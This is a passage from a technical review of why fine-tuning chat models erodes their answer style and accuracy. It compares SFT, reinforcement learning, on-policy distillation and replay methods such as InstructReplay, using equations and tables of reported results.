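### How learning a style can cause wrong answers

The accounts so far explain a change of style better than a loss of accuracy. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (October 2026), Liang, Jin and colleagues proved that a change of style can reduce accuracy, even when every training answer is correct.

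Their model is far simpler than a chat model. It answers each prompt with a single token, and each of two possible meanings has several wordings, such as "4" and "four" for one and "5" and "five" for the other. The prompt is a vector $\mathbf{x}$, and the score of token $a$ is

$$\langle \mathbf{w}_a,\mathbf{x}\rangle=\langle \boldsymbol{\alpha}^{(b)},\mathbf{x}\rangle+\langle \boldsymbol{\beta}_a,\mathbf{x}\rangle$$

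The vector $\boldsymbol{\alpha}^{(b)}$ is the average of the weights for all wordings of meaning $b$, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}_a$ distinguishes one wording from the others. The model outputs the token with the highest total score.

Suppose that on some prompt the model scores the correct meaning 1 point above the wrong one, regardless of wording. Fine-tuning on another task then adds 1.5 points to one wording of the wrong meaning because of its style. The token for that wording now has the highest score, so the model answers incorrectly, even though the correct meaning still leads by 1 point on average across wordings.

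SFT creates such preferences because it copies the wordings in the examples. Liang and colleagues show that, starting from no preference, the average step in $\boldsymbol{\beta}_a$ has a component

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\rho(a)-\frac{1}{M}\right)\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

where $\rho(a)$ is how often the examples use wording $a$ when its meaning is correct, $M$ is the number of wordings per meaning, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average prompt of the new task. The preference therefore grows along whatever the new prompts have in common, and it shows up on any old prompt that shares those features. This is close to the explanation based on chat markers, with errors as an added consequence.

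Reinforcement learning that rewards only the correct meaning doesn't favour any particular wording. In the model, it shifts the balance between the meanings in the same direction as SFT but leaves the style part at zero. When training starts from perfect accuracy on an old task, SFT causes errors on both the old and the new task for a period, while reinforcement learning causes none. The proof requires a new task whose average prompt isn't zero and examples that favour one wording more strongly for one meaning than for the other. With small enough steps, the errors disappear as SFT continues.

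Simulations with eight tasks in a row gave the same result. With only 25 examples per task, reinforcement learning also made errors, but fewer than SFT at every learning rate. When the examples had no preferred wording, the average effect disappeared.

The theory assumes one-token answers, so it does not cover length or reasoning over many steps. But it may explain why the maths solutions in one of Shi and colleagues' experiments kept their length but lost accuracy, since training on another source's answers can teach wording preferences without making answers shorter.

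### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The advantage of reinforcement learning in this small model also appears in real ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT and with GRPO on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. GRPO rewarded only correct answers and used no KL penalty. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, SFT had substantially lowered scores on six other benchmarks, including IFEval, while GRPO had left them nearly unchanged.

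They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best was the KL divergence between the initial model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image network, where training could run to completion. The network had to label handwritten digits as even or odd, and forgetting meant getting worse at recognising clothes. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many solutions were equally good. The size of the change in the network's weights explained at most 58% of the variation in its forgetting.

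In a direct test on the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to what the network would already have given, and used it for SFT. The network trained this way forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. The forgetting in ordinary SFT therefore comes from the answers it copies.

Suppose a chat model answers a factual question correctly and in full 60% of the time, correctly but tersely 10% of the time, and wrongly 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards correctness could remove the wrong answers and keep the two correct kinds in their old proportions, which gives 86% full answers and 14% terse ones. This preserves the style, and the new distribution's divergence from the old one is $\log(1/0.7)$, or about 0.36. SFT on correct, terse answers trains the model toward giving only those. The result would be just as accurate,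 but it would lose the full style, and its divergence from the old distribution would be $\log(1/0.1)$, or about 2.3.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying conditions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the accurate solution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. The proof uses $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the reverse of the direction that best predicted forgetting. This mismatch probably doesn't matter, since the reverse direction still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting in the image task. They also don't explain why a large change on the new task disrupts old ones, so their relation needs an additional account, such as one based on shared chat markers.

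In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage with other models and tasks. They trained models on instruction-following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). For SFT, they used correct answers written by a larger Llama model. The table gives, in percentage points, the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tasks, which included maths and two safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

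| Model | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

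Chen and colleagues removed the differences between SFT and GRPO one at a time. Dropping the KL penalty had little effect, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, learned less than GRPO on most tasks but also forgot little. Shenfeld and colleagues had similarly found that training only on a model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. The remaining difference from SFT is that these methods use on-policy data, which the model generates itself during training.

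To prevent forgetting, the training data has to stay close to what the current model would write. Models still forgot a great deal when trained on correct answers they had written before training began. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write fresh answers at the start of each pass, SFT caused little or no forgetting and reached about the same accuracy on the trained task.

To explain the difference, they modelled old and new behaviour as two humps in a probability curve. SFT tends to spread probability over everything in the data, while reinforcement learning tends to concentrate it on particular humps. If the model can form only one hump, SFT forgets slightly less. When it covers 90% of the new behaviour, it has lost 64% of its overlap with the old, compared with 70% for reinforcement learning. With two humps, SFT forgets more, losing 12% of the old behaviour, while reinforcement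 learning moves the spare hump and leaves the old one mostly intact. A chat model has many behaviours, so the second case is probably closer to reality.

The KL relation reported by Shenfeld and colleagues did not always hold in experiments by Chen and colleagues, so the divergence is better understood as a useful but imperfect predictor.

On-policy reinforcement learning preserves an answer style when the reward doesn't depend on it, but not under every reward. PPO is on-policy, yet it more than doubled answer length on WebGPT because long answers earned higher rewards.

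### Predictions that separate the accounts

The table shows what each account implies about the effect of training on long answers, scores on tests such as MMLU that compare the probabilities of fixed options, and how easily the old style should come back. Several entries are inferences because the original work didn't address the point.

| Account | Training on long answers | Tests that compare option probabilities | Recovery |
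|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chat markers | Other answers lengthen, mainly under similar system prompts | Little change, because the test supplies the start of the reply | Easier under a system prompt unlike the one in training |
| Format specialisation | Other answers take on the long format | Little change in knowledge | Easy with new examples of varied formats |
| Changed guess about the task | Other answers lengthen if the data suggest a task that needs length | Little change when solved examples show the task | Easy, perhaps with a clearer prompt alone |
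| Elasticity | Style fades whatever the length of the new answers | Little change, because pretraining knowledge holds | Hard, because it means moving away from pretraining again |
| Style preferences that cause errors | Errors if the long answers have a strong style of their own | Scores can fall | Needs training that removes the preference |
| KL divergence on the new task | More forgetting the further the answers are from the model's own | Scores can fall with the others | No clear prediction |

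Shi and colleagues found that MMLU scores stayed steady. The first four accounts all allow for this, so it does little to help us choose between them. It does suggest that neither of the last two is enough to explain the damage by itself, since a general disruption of old skills should have lowered MMLU scores too.

Long training answers are more useful for comparing the theories. Training on them lengthened GPT-4.1's other answers, which elasticity does not explain. The other theories are compatible with this result and with one another. For example, the KL divergence could determine how much a model changes, while the chat markers determine where the change appears.

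The changed-guess account and elasticity differ most in what they predict about recovery. If a better prompt restores full answers without any training, the ability to write them must have survived. Recovery through further training is harder to interpret, because a model that never had a style can also learn it quickly. Zhao and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to set the usual answer length of a base model. To show that fine-tuning had only hidden the old style, a researcher would have to train the fine-tuned model and its base model on the same examples, and find that the fine-tuned model needs far fewer of them to produce that style.

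## Experiments that try to restore the lost style

A fine-tuned model that writes one sentence in place of a letter may have lost the ability to write letters, or it may still have the ability but not use it. Researchers usually try to tell which by restoring the old behaviour with a small intervention. If a little training on general chat restores a model's maths scores, the ability must have survived, because the chat can't have taught it maths.

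This reasoning works only if the repair is too small, or too unrelated to the ability, to teach it from scratch. That is a safe assumption for olympiad problems but not for answer style, which even a base model learns quickly. None of the experiments described here compared the fine-tuned model with its base model. A failed repair is also ambiguous, because the ability may be gone or the repair may have been poor.

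### An assistant trained on company documents

In October 2025, Thinking Machines tried to build an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. The team trained Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model, on the raw documents. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 85% to 45%. A model can therefore lose much of its ability to follow instructions without being trained on short answers.

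The team then mixed chat data into the training. They took general prompts from the public Tülu 3 dataset and had the initial Qwen3-8B answer them. With 30% chat data, the IFEval score fell only from 85% to 79%. No mixture kept the original score, not even one made entirely of chat data. With LoRA, the model learned less about the company and still lost some of its instruction-following.

Finally, they repaired the mixed model by on-policy distillation, with the initial Qwen3-8B as the teacher and only the Tülu 3 prompts as material.

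| Model | Company questions | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

The distillation that produced the table's 83% started from the model that scored 79%, so it recovered four of the six points that model had lost. Thinking Machines reports no result for repairing the model that scored 45%.

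The rise in company knowledge from 36% to 41% is arguably the better evidence that something had been hidden. The distillation used no company documents, so it couldn't have added any knowledge of the company. If the rise isn't noise, the model already contained the information for those answers but had failed to produce them.

### How the distillation works

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own answers, which a teacher model scores token by token. In this repair the student is the fine-tuned model and the teacher is the initial one. Each round has four steps:

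1. The student answers a batch of general prompts. Thinking Machines used 64 prompts and four answers to each.
2. The teacher reads each answer and computes the probability it would have given to every token. It doesn't write anything, which keeps this step cheap.
3. Each token gets a reward equal to the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. The student then writes new answers.

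The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The average of $-r_t$ over the tokens that the student $\pi_\theta$ would write at that point is the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}})$. Engineers call this the reverse KL because ordinary distillation averages over the teacher's tokens instead.

Suppose that after one complete sentence the student ends its answer with probability 0.6, while the teacher would end with probability 0.1. The reward is $\log(0.1/0.6)$, or about −1.79, for ending and $\log(0.9/0.4)$, or about +0.81, for continuing, so the update favours continuing. The average reward is about −0.75, and it reaches its maximum of zero only when the two models' probabilities match.

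RLHF already uses this quantity as its penalty for moving away from a reference model. On-policy distillation drops the reward model, keeps the penalty and uses the initial model as the reference. Thinking Machines points out that programmers can add on-policy distillation to some reinforcement learning software by changing one line. The method also identifies which tokens were at fault, whereas a reward model normally gives one score for the whole answer.

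The method is limited for badly damaged models because the student learns only from tokens it writes itself. Training therefore mostly reinforces behaviors the student already shows sometimes. If a model almost never writes a second sentence, the teacher has few second sentences to reward.

### Later attempts at the same repair

*Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) describes an e-commerce search model that got noticeably worse at following instructions, reasoning and dialogue during training on shopping data. Its developers couldn't replay the original pretraining text because it is proprietary, so they distilled from the original model instead.

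Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, ran a harder test of the repair on two specialised models, one fine-tuned from Qwen3-4B for role-play and one from Qwen3-8B for medical reasoning. Each model being repaired, the student, had two teachers. The original model scored the student's answers to general prompts, and the specialised model scored its answers to prompts from the new field, to preserve the new skill.

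| Model and test | Initial | Specialised | Ordinary distillation | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, IFEval | 83.2 | 67.7 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
| Role-play, creative writing | 65.8 | 4.2 | 13.7 | 33.3 |
| Medical, IFEval | 84.7 | 49.0 | 48.1 | 59.9 |
| Medical, creative writing | 36.5 | 36.4 | 33.0 | 31.8 |

In the role-play model, ordinary distillation recovered about three quarters of the loss on IFEval but only 15% of the loss in creative writing. A developer who checked only IFEval would have thought the repair nearly complete. The creative writing scores measure which answers a judge prefers, so they are closer to what users mean by a helpful style.

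The medical results are worse. The medical model is also derived from Qwen3-8B, and its IFEval score of 49% is close to that of the model Thinking Machines trained only on documents. Ordinary distillation did not improve the model.

Chen, Ou and colleagues attribute the problem to using two teachers. The updates that restored general ability mostly opposed those that preserved the new skill, and averaging them in the same step cancelled part of each. Their improved method takes three steps towards the original model for every one towards the specialised model, and it concentrates on the answers where student and teacher disagree most, but it recovered less than a third of what the medical model had lost on IFEval. Thinking Machines used a single teacher, which avoided the conflict, so it is hard to say how well its simpler repair would have worked here.

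*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) shows, in two runs on a small reasoning model, that lowering the distillation loss does not by itself improve instruction-following.

Ordinary SFT may also restore lost behavior. The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation model that regained its instruction-following after training on a mixture of recommendation tasks and general instructions at a quarter of the earlier learning rate. But instruction data can teach instruction-following directly, so the recovery is weak evidence that the old ability had survived.

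### Training a model on its own answers

SFT can lower a model's instruction-following score even when the model is trained on its own answers. Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer the Tülu 3 prompts and then trained the same model on those answers. Its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate, although this training should be harmless because the answers match, on average, what the model already does.

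Thinking Machines proposes that chance differences between batches start the decline. Suppose the model stops after a certain sentence 10% of the time. Of 20 sampled answers that reach this point, two would stop there on average, but in some batches four will, and training on such a batch makes stopping more likely. The stored answers then come from an earlier version of the model, so they are off-policy, and small errors can build up over a long answer. On-policy distillation avoids this because the student keeps writing new answers and the teacher stays fixed.

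The mathematics supports only part of this account. Shi and colleagues derive the gradient on the model's token scores when the training target is a single token $Z$ sampled from the initial model:

$$g=q-e_Z,\qquad \mathbb{E}[g]=q-q_0$$

Here $q_0$ holds the initial model's probabilities, $q$ holds the current ones, and $e_Z$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere. At the start $q=q_0$, so the gradients average to zero, but each individual gradient is nonzero. In the example, one answer in ten raises the score for stopping by 0.9, and the other nine each lower it by 0.1.

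Once the model has drifted, however, the average gradient pulls it back towards $q_0$, at least in the contexts that the stored answers contain. Sampling noise should therefore make the model fluctuate around its starting point, and fluctuate more when the learning rate is high. This fits the finding that the decline eventually stopped when the team steadily lowered the learning rate during training, although the score had not recovered by the end.

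Later work doesn't confirm that SFT on a model's own answers always does harm. When Shi and colleagues mixed such answers into their training on new facts, scores on the five general tests fell by an average of 3.1 points. Scores fell by 2.4 points when the model instead had to match the initial model's full probabilities, which removes the sampling noise in the targets, so that noise can explain only a small part of the drop.

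Some models even improve when trained on their own answers. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-8B gained an average of 4.6 points in maths, 2.7 in science and 5.0 in coding after training on answers it had written and checked itself. However, checking the answers adds information that plain sampling lacks, and those tests don't measure instruction-following.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives Thinking Machines more support. The teacher was a version of the student itself, and SFT on the teacher's successful answers caused more forgetting than on-policy distillation did, as measured by tests that included IFEval.

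The learning rate may explain much of the disagreement. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools by ordinary SFT with different settings. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.0 point lower on the new task but 9.3 points higher on a set of older abilities. On-policy distillation worked across a wider range of learning rates, but it also caused a lot of forgetting when the rate was too high. Joshi and colleagues didn't train models on their own unmodified answers. Still, Thinking Machines had chosen its learning rate for good results in the document experiment, and a rate chosen that way can be well above the one that preserves old behaviour.

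### Reasoning in another model's voice

A 2026 study of SFT on answers written by a different model provides the strongest evidence that an ability can survive. The researchers used LoRA to train chat models from several families on other models' answers to Alpaca's general instructions. They then gave each model 200 problems from each of four tests. Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held up, but some models became much worse at MATH-500 and at olympiad problems. Removing the few simple maths questions from the training data made no difference.

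Qwen models also lost accuracy after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger, so imitating a weaker model can't be the whole explanation. The researchers think that a model adopts the other model's style and then reasons badly in it. For example, Qwen models normally format their solutions with LaTeX and markdown, but stopped after training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

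To test this, the researchers trained the damaged models on a small number of general chat answers that the same models had written before the damage. Maths performance usually recovered quickly. Chat answers can't teach a model to solve olympiad problems, so the damaged models must have kept most of that ability.

The researchers got a similar effect without any training by prefilling, which means writing the start of an answer and having the model continue it. They started a damaged Qwen model's solutions with text from the original Qwen. Such an opening could help any model by solving part of the problem, so they also gave Qwen openings to Llama models. The damaged Qwen improved much faster than the Llama models, which suggests that the opening mainly brought back its old way of working.

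In another run, the researchers labelled half of the training examples "mode A" and the other half "mode B" in the system prompt, and used the other model's voice only in mode B. Maths performance fell only in mode B. The same parameters could therefore support both ways of reasoning, at least when training had separated them.

Other results are consistent with some real loss. The researchers gave a damaged Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The gap to the initial model narrowed but didn't close. The narrowing is weaker evidence than it looks, because repeated attempts shrink almost any gap. If one model solves a problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time, their chances of at least one success in 64 attempts are almost 100% and about 96%.

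Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems restored performance in some models but not others, though the researchers suspect that better settings would have helped. When they trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, the Qwen models still recovered fully after training on their own old answers, but Llama-3.3-70B did not.

The study measured accuracy, not answer length or readers' preferences. Its results still bear on style because a model can rely on its habits of layout and explanation to solve problems, so a model that loses those habits can appear to have lost the ability.

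### Why IFEval collapses in some studies and holds in others

IFEval scores did not drop much when models were trained to imitate another chat model, but they fell sharply after training on short facts or company documents. The table compares these results with those of Chen, Ou and colleagues.

| Training material | Source | Change on IFEval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answers of about 30 tokens | Technical and biomedical documents | −44.9 |
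| Raw company documents | The company | −40 |
| Medical reasoning | Medical SFT and reinforcement learning | −35.7 |
| Role-play dialogue | A role-play dataset | −15.5 |
| Answers to general instructions | Another chat model | Mostly none |

The content of the training data seems to matter most. Alpaca consists of varied instructions, and a competent chat model's answers mostly follow them. Fine-tuning on those answers continues to train a model to follow instructions, though in a different voice, whereas fine-tuning on facts about brain tissue or pages of company notes does not.

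Short replies explain part of the collapse after training on short facts. But the collapse can also happen without short replies, since the medical model lost almost as much after it was trained to reason at length.

In one comparison by Shi and colleagues, training on someone else's answers to general instructions did some harm to IFEval and maths scores, but far less than leaving out general instructions. They added the instructions to the training on facts and varied only who had answered them. IFEval scores fell by 7.4 points with answers from a public dataset and by 4.0 with the model's own, compared with 44.9 when the training contained no general instructions. In maths the losses were 4.3, 0.3 and 28.0 points, in the same order.

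The studies also used different training settings. LoRA may have helped the models that kept their IFEval scores, but it doesn't prevent the damage by itself. When Shi and colleagues used it to teach the short facts, scores on the five general tests still fell by an average of 13.7 points, compared with 28.1 when they trained all the parameters. The learning rate may also be a factor, since it strongly affected forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

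### Hidden and erased at the same time

Recoveries could be incomplete because fine-tuning hides some of what a model knew and erases the rest. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, separated the two effects in a small language model that had learned facts about invented people. They split the possible answers, such as the names of home towns, in half. One group of people, A, had answers from the first half, and another group, B, had answers from the second. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second half.

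The model's recall of the facts about group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts. Recall then partly recovered, even though no facts about group A reappeared in training, before declining slowly and permanently.

A simplified model explains the collapse. Each fact has a key, the internal signal that stands for the question:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is specific to one, and $\alpha$ sets how much they share. While the new facts all push towards the same half of the answers, training moves the internal state $h_a$ of every old fact at roughly the same rate:

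$$\dot h_a\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The old facts all shift together, so the differences between them remain, but the shift favours answers from the wrong half. If the right town scored two points higher than another town and the shift adds three points to the other town's score, the model outputs the wrong town, though it has not lost the information about the person.

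Palit and colleagues checked this by subtracting the average change from the old facts' output scores. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline that came from changes specific to each fact.

They found the same pattern in OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model. When the model was trained on invented people with random attributes, its recall of old facts collapsed and then partly recovered, but when it was trained on real products, its recall never recovered. A product's type gives a hint about its maker, so the common shift kept helping the model learn the new facts and training never reversed it. They then removed the largest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

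These experiments concern facts, so applying their results to style is an inference. Thousands of training answers that are all short could easily produce a common shift towards stopping early. Brevity also stays useful throughout training, as the hints did for real products, which would explain why the old style doesn't return by itself. The same edit would be a good test of this idea. If removing one direction from the changes in SmolLM3's weights made its letters long again, the style must have survived, because the edit contains no examples that could have retaught it.

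## Experiments that try to protect the style during fine-tuning

Trying to restore a lost style after fine-tuning tests whether it is still in the model, while trying to protect it during fine-tuning gives evidence about where it was being lost. If holding a model's behaviour steady on one kind of text keeps the letters it writes long, and doing the same on another kind does not, the first kind is closer to where the damage happens. However, a method can also protect the old style by teaching the model less, so how much the model learned matters as much as how much it forgot.

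### How InstructReplay works

InstructReplay, the method that Shi and colleagues propose, is a form of replay. Before fine-tuning, the initial model answers 9,600 general prompts once. The prompts divide equally among instruction following, academic questions, maths, programming and translation. Each training step then combines 32 of the short factual answers with 32 of these saved answers and reduces the loss

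$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}(\theta)+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(r,z)}\left[\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t=1}^{|z|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid r,z_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid r,z_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the new facts. In the second term, $r$ is a general prompt, $z$ is the initial model's saved answer to it, and $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the next-token probabilities of the initial model and the model being trained. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.25.

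Suppose that after the first sentence of a saved letter, the initial model stops with probability 0.1, and training on short answers has raised that probability to 0.6 in the new model. The penalty's gradient on the end token's score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the penalty makes stopping less likely. Where the two models agree, the gradient is zero.

On-policy distillation also compares the fine-tuned model with the initial model, but on text that the fine-tuned model writes. If the fine-tuned model stops after one sentence, there are no later sentences to compare. InstructReplay supplies the initial model's whole letter, so training also covers the later sentences.

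For small changes $\delta$ to the initial parameters $\theta_0$, the penalty is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\theta_0+\delta)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

The matrix $H$ depends only on how parameter changes affect the model's outputs within the saved answers. A change that does not affect those outputs is not penalized, so the model can still learn new facts. However, behaviour that the saved answers do not demonstrate is not directly protected.

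In the six runs, InstructReplay cut average forgetting on the five general tests from 28.1 points to 2.4. This average counts only declines, so gains on one test don't offset losses on another. The models learned the facts about as well with InstructReplay as without it, gaining 15.5 points compared with 15.2. When asked for the all-lowercase letter about voting, SmolLM3 trained with InstructReplay wrote 195 words and kept to lowercase.

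Some damage remained. SmolLM3 lost 11 points in programming in both of its runs, and Phi-4-mini lost 10 in maths after the engineering training.

### Which part of the replay protects the style

Shi and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to find out what made the difference. The table gives averages over the six runs, with relative length measured on IFEval prompts.

| What the model also trained on | Forgetting (points) | Change on IFEval (points) | Relative length |
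|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.1 | −44.9 | 0.11 |
| The factual answers again, with a KL penalty | 20.6 | −43.3 | 0.19 |
| The initial model's free text, outside the chat template | 9.2 | −14.2 | 0.62 |
| General prompts with a public dataset's answers | 7.5 | −7.4 | 0.74 |
| General prompts with the initial model's answers, as plain SFT | 3.1 | −4.0 | 0.82 |
| The same prompts and answers, with a KL penalty (InstructReplay) | 2.4 | −2.6 | 0.85 |

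All six versions learned between 14.0 and 15.7 points' worth of new facts, so the differences in forgetting do not come from weaker learning.

The context of the replay mattered most. Keeping the model close to its initial probabilities on the factual answers barely helped, even though the penalty was the same as in InstructReplay. Part of this gap may come from the amount of text, because the factual answers contain only about a tenth as many tokens as the saved general answers. Shi and colleagues matched the length of the free text to that of the saved answers, but it still left almost four times as much forgetting as the saved answers did.

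The free-text results also count against the theory that short answers are tied only to the chat template's markers. The free text contains no user request and no marker that opens the assistant's turn, yet replaying it prevented about two thirds of the loss on IFEval. Fine-tuning had probably made the model more likely to stop in many kinds of text. The researchers generated the free text with stopping switched off, so it ran on for hundreds of tokens, and matching the initial model on this text may have kept the end token's probability down. The remaining third of the loss fits the marker theory better, since replay in real assistant turns prevented most of that remainder.

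The next most important factor was the source of the replayed answers. With the same prompts and loss, forgetting was 7.5 points when the answers came from the dataset and 3.1 points when the initial model generated them. The initial model's answers did better in five of the six runs. The exception, by a narrow margin, was Qwen3-4B in biomedicine.

The two sets of answers differ in more than authorship, though. Much of the gap came from SmolLM3, whose MMLU score fell by 18 and 12 points when it trained on the dataset's answers. Shi and colleagues noticed that about half of the dataset's academic answers opened with an empty reasoning block, which SmolLM3 had begun to imitate. When they removed these blocks and retrained the model, the imitation stopped, but MMLU did not recover and overall forgetting rose to about 15 points. The loss could come from other formatting, the quality of the answers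 or a change in what the model knew.

The form of the loss mattered least. Training the model to reproduce the initial model's saved tokens worked almost as well as training it to match the initial model's full probabilities, as expected, because the two losses have the same average gradient.

The statistical evidence follows the same order. Shi and colleagues combined learning and forgetting into one score and resampled the test questions to estimate its uncertainty. InstructReplay was clearly better than replay with free text in four of the six runs, and clearly better than replay with the dataset's answers in two runs. It was never clearly better than plain SFT on the model's own answers.

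These controls also show that keeping answers long is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to preserve accuracy. The models that replayed the dataset's answers kept the length of their MATH-500 solutions but lost accuracy. With InstructReplay, the solutions shrank to 88% of their original length, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

### General instructions that do not stop a habit

Adding general instructions to the training does not always help. In experiments from 2026, researchers trained chat models, usually a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, on requests that carried a language tag. The tag always called for English, and the answers were in English, as they would have been anyway. After training, the model answered in English even when the tag called for Spanish, although it had obeyed such tags before.

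The same thing happened with register. One prompt instructed the model to write like a seven-year-old if the year was 2025 and like an academic otherwise. After training only on prompts dated 2025, the model wrote like a seven-year-old whatever the date.

The researchers then mixed in unrelated instructions, with answers from public datasets, so that these made up 90% of the training data. Habits generally still spread. Most needed less than ten times as much training in total, which is the amount they would have needed if the general data had only diluted the narrow examples. For those habits, each narrow example had more effect in the mixture than on its own.

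This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, who prevented most of the damage by using an equal mixture of new and general examples. The results most likely differ because of what the general examples cover. General instructions seldom include a tag that calls for Spanish, so a model can answer them perfectly while ignoring such tags. By contrast, InstructReplay's saved answers cover instruction following, maths and programming, which the tests also measure. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this overlap.

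Another result from the language experiments supports this explanation. The model still followed a tag for Spanish after training on tags that varied among English, French and German, but not after training on tags that varied among English, British English and Scottish English. The examples apparently have to vary the behaviour being protected, and adding more unrelated requests is not a substitute.

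Who wrote the general answers may explain another part of the disagreement. In a later run, the researchers used general answers written by the initial model. General abilities held up better and habits spread less often than with answers from a public dataset. This agrees with InstructReplay's comparison of the two kinds of answer, although the researchers also changed the source of the prompts.

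The two groups also measured different things. The language experiments tested requests that differed from the training requests by only a few words, where a habit is most likely to spread. Most of the models kept their general ability to follow instructions, and a benchmark average could easily fail to show that a model ignored a single tag.

This suggests that replay can keep letters and maths solutions long while answers to other requests may still get shorter. For example, someone might ask the fine-tuned SmolLM3 to explain in detail one of the biomedical findings it had just learned. That request resembles the training questions much more than a letter does, and the replay data contains no examples that distinguish it from those questions. Shi and colleagues did not test such requests.

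### Smaller updates and rewritten answers

Other methods work on the new examples alone. Shi and colleagues compared several of them on the same facts.

| Method | New facts learned (points) | Forgetting (points) | Relative length on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 15.2 | 28.1 | 0.11 |
| LoRA | 5.1 | 13.7 | 0.21 |
| Answers rewritten by the initial model | 12.7 | 11.5 | 0.53 |
| InstructReplay | 15.5 | 2.4 | 0.85 |

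LoRA, which restricts how the parameters can change, halved the forgetting compared with ordinary SFT but also cut learning by two thirds. After LoRA training, SmolLM3 answered slightly fewer questions about the engineering facts correctly than before. For each point gained on the new facts, models lost 2.7 points to forgetting with LoRA and 1.8 with ordinary SFT. In this comparison, LoRA mainly made the model learn less. Shi and colleagues tried only one rank and one learning rate, so other settings might give a better balance.

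In rewriting, the initial model receives each question with its correct answer and puts the answer into its own words before ordinary SFT. The rewritten answers are more probable under the initial model, which by the KL account should reduce forgetting. They are also longer, averaging between 40 and 142 tokens depending on the model and subject, compared with about 30 for the originals. Replies to IFEval prompts stayed at about half their original length, but the experiment cannot show whether the higher probability or the greater length of the training answers was responsible.

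The benefit varied, with forgetting ranging from 3.7 points for Qwen3-4B on the engineering facts to 27.2 for SmolLM3 in biomedicine. Rewriting can also introduce errors. One rewritten answer expanded a computer graphics abbreviation in a way the source did not support. In a check of 192 rewritten answers containing numbers, 178 kept all the original figures.

In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) first run ordinary SFT, save ten versions of the model along the way and have each version answer the training questions. They then train a fresh copy of the initial model on a mixture of these answers and the original ones. The idea is that SFT does harm by forcing a changing model to match fixed answers, even after the model has found other valid ones.

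Their own measurements only partly support this. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems, its score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 66.9% to 45.2%. They link such drops to a late stage of training, when the model's loss on unseen maths problems starts to rise. But the score had already fallen to 52.3% when that loss was at its lowest, so about two thirds of the drop came before that stage.

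### Moving towards the new behaviour in stages

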